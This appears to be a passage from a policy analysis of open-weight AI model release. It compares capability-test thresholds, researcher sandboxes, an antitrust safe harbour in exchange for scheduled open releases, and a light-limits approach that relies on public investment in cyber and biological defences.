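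Thresholds can also become outdated, particularly those based on computing, because training gets cheaper every year. Toh and Jain would therefore use computing only as a first filter and rely mainly on tests of dangerous abilities. Those tests will need updating too, but a safety institute can replace a test much faster than Congress can amend a law.

Unequal access for researchers is harder to fix. Özcan and colleagues point to dbGaP, a US database of genetic and health information, and UK Biobank, which both give sensitive data only to approved researchers. A professor at a well-known university would probably get approval more easily than an independent researcher or a critic of the company. More approvals would also mean more chances for a leak like the one that spread Meta's first LLaMA model.

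With a sandbox, the developer doesn't have to hand over the model file, and a committee outside the company could decide applications for access by published criteria and hear appeals. But somebody has to pay for the computers and staff, and the developer could still limit which experiments the sandbox allows.

As another partial solution, *Position* (2025) proposes requiring any laboratory that releases a frontier model to also publish a small "analog" model, distilled from the large one and trained with the same data and objectives. Researchers everywhere could study the small model and share what they learned. This would help them study training methods, but they would learn much less about dangerous abilities that only the large model has. If the small model had those abilities too, publishing it would spread them.

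### Antitrust protection in exchange for open releases

Antitrust law, as Americans call competition law, restricts agreements between rival companies. In a memo for the Manhattan Institute, Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer propose relaxing it for laboratories that agree to publish open models:

1. A laboratory claims a safe harbour, meaning legal protection when it works with its rivals against security threats, theft and distillation.
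2. In return, it commits to publishing capable open-weight versions of its models on a predictable schedule.
3. It publishes each version only after the version passes an independent risk evaluation.

The Manhattan Institute's *New Policy Memo*, the newsletter announcing the plan, describes the releases as an obligation for any laboratory that claims the protection. A laboratory could still avoid the releases by not claiming the protection.

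The proposal is meant to make American open models more dependable. A business that builds a product on one doesn't know when, or whether, a better version will follow. Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face in the year to February 2026, compared with 36.5% for American models. Among models with more than 20 billion weights, 81% of Chinese models had one of two very permissive licences, compared with 29% of American models.

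Gupta and colleagues admit that the releases would have to be good enough to compete with Chinese models, safe enough to publish, and not so revealing that they threaten the laboratories' intellectual property. They think meeting all three demands is possible, but only within a narrow range. To compete with Kimi K3.1 Pro in early December 2026, an American company would have had to publish a model fairly close to what it was selling.

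The start-up would have no new duties and might get a better free model to build on, though it would also face a stronger free competitor. The exchange wouldn't stop the foreign release. If a tested American model were nearly as good, many businesses might choose it, but an attacker would still choose the model that was best at hacking. Cooperation against distillation might weaken the foreign developer's next model, but only if the developer had relied on outputs from American models.

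The rules would also have to cover what happens when a scheduled model fails its evaluation. A company that kept its antitrust protection after a failure would have a reason to submit models that will fail, but one that stood to lose it would have a reason to pressure the evaluator. Congress could require a weaker replacement within a fixed time, so that the company would still have to meet its commitment but wouldn't lose its protection immediately.

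The schedule could also become outdated. A law that required a particular benchmark score might soon oblige companies to publish only models that nobody wanted. Requiring them to match the best open model at the time would avoid this. But if that model were dangerous, the requirement would push companies towards publishing another dangerous one, so the risk evaluation would have to take priority over the schedule.

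Antitrust officials doubt that companies need the protection. According to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson said that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that the combination could protect established companies from competition. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said the law doesn't prohibit legitimate cooperation on safety and security. A 2014 government policy statement already says that sharing technical information about cyber threats is unlikely to cause antitrust problems.

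If the officials are right, laboratories already have most of what Congress would be offering, and few would publish a valuable model in exchange for it. The offer would be more attractive if it also covered agreements to slow down development. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that a court could treat such agreements as illegal limits on output, and that existing safe harbours give only partial protection. But an exemption that broad would make it easier for the largest companies to work together to delay products or keep prices high.

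Supporters can reply that an official's assurance isn't as good as a law, because private companies can bring antitrust cases too and aren't bound by a government policy statement. Lawfare has published proposals for safe harbours that would give responsible cooperation a clearer legal basis. A narrow safe harbour could cover threat reports, stolen weights and fraudulent accounts while leaving prices and release dates under ordinary law. It would be safer than a broad exemption but less valuable to the companies, so Congress could ask for fewer open releases in return.

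The US government could also encourage more American open models without granting an antitrust exemption. In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) argues that the United States should make safer open-weight models a national priority. Public funding would cost taxpayers money, but the government could choose which models to support without letting the largest laboratories coordinate more closely.

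### Light limits and investment in defences

Many supporters of open models would put few limits on release and rely on stronger defences. On 27 July 2026, Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, which wants regulators to treat open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities". Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) lists SpaceXAI and Thinking Machines among its founding members. The industry's July letter, as published by Microsoft (2026), says that openness "may be one of the most important paths to AI safety and security".

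Under the lightest version, developers would test their own models and decide when to publish them. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes the company's plan to do this, with safety tests, staged releases, support for defenders and research into separating dangerous abilities from general intelligence. These steps are sensible but voluntary, so they don't restrain a less careful developer.

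Governments would do most of their work outside the AI companies. They could pay for software repairs and security staff, help hospitals replace old equipment, share warnings between countries and prepare for biological attacks. The Centre for Future Generations' *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy* recommends this kind of preparation partly because Europe doesn't control the powerful models that people there may use or face. It also suggests protecting the specialised data needed to adapt models for dangerous purposes, which can be harder to obtain than the models. But the Centre, the think tank where Özcan and colleagues work, also wants tiered release, so its proposals support spending on defence but not light limits.

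The start-up could publish its translation model immediately, without official approval. In the foreign case, defences can still reduce the damage, because repaired software is harder to attack whichever model the attacker uses. But if the foreign developer is at the frontier and publishes straight away, only defences already in place will help, because there will be no time to prepare others.

A recent scare over PHP, the programming language behind roughly 70% of websites, shows how well defence can work when developers respond quickly. Several government websites went offline after American, European and British security agencies warned of serious flaws, and PHP's developers soon released a fix. In an article quoted in the Manhattan Institute newsletter, Dario Marino adds that the companies most at risk of attack tend to spend too little on defence. Public money is most useful for those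 companies and for local services such as hospitals and water systems, because the owners of well-known software already have strong reasons to protect it.

The money available is modest compared with the industry's spending. In November, Senate appropriators proposed about $2.68 billion for the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect US infrastructure, for the 2027 financial year, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. That is about 30% of what Anthropic alone spent on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. The comparison suggests that a policy of heavy investment would need much more than CISA currently receives, though it doesn't show how much protection the money buys.

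Light limits would also do the least to hold closed developers to account before they release a model. Customers could still leave those developers, and state safety laws would still apply. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. But no official would have to approve a new model, and open competitors have so far put little pressure on prices for the most demanding work.

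The main objection is that defences may arrive too late, especially in biology. Supporters can reply that some measures, such as better ventilation and secure backups, work without knowing the exact threat. They can add that society needs defences under any release policy, because a foreign developer may ignore the rules. Both points are good reasons to start building defences now, but weaker reasons to drop pre-release tests before the defences are finished.

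A government could instead relax its limits as defences improve. Tse and colleagues set risk thresholds based on a model's abilities, who might misuse it, where people use it and how resilient society is. For example, if a model could exploit a known set of software flaws, officials might allow its release once most hospitals had installed the fixes. They would need to set a deadline in advance, or hospitals that never updated could delay the release indefinitely.
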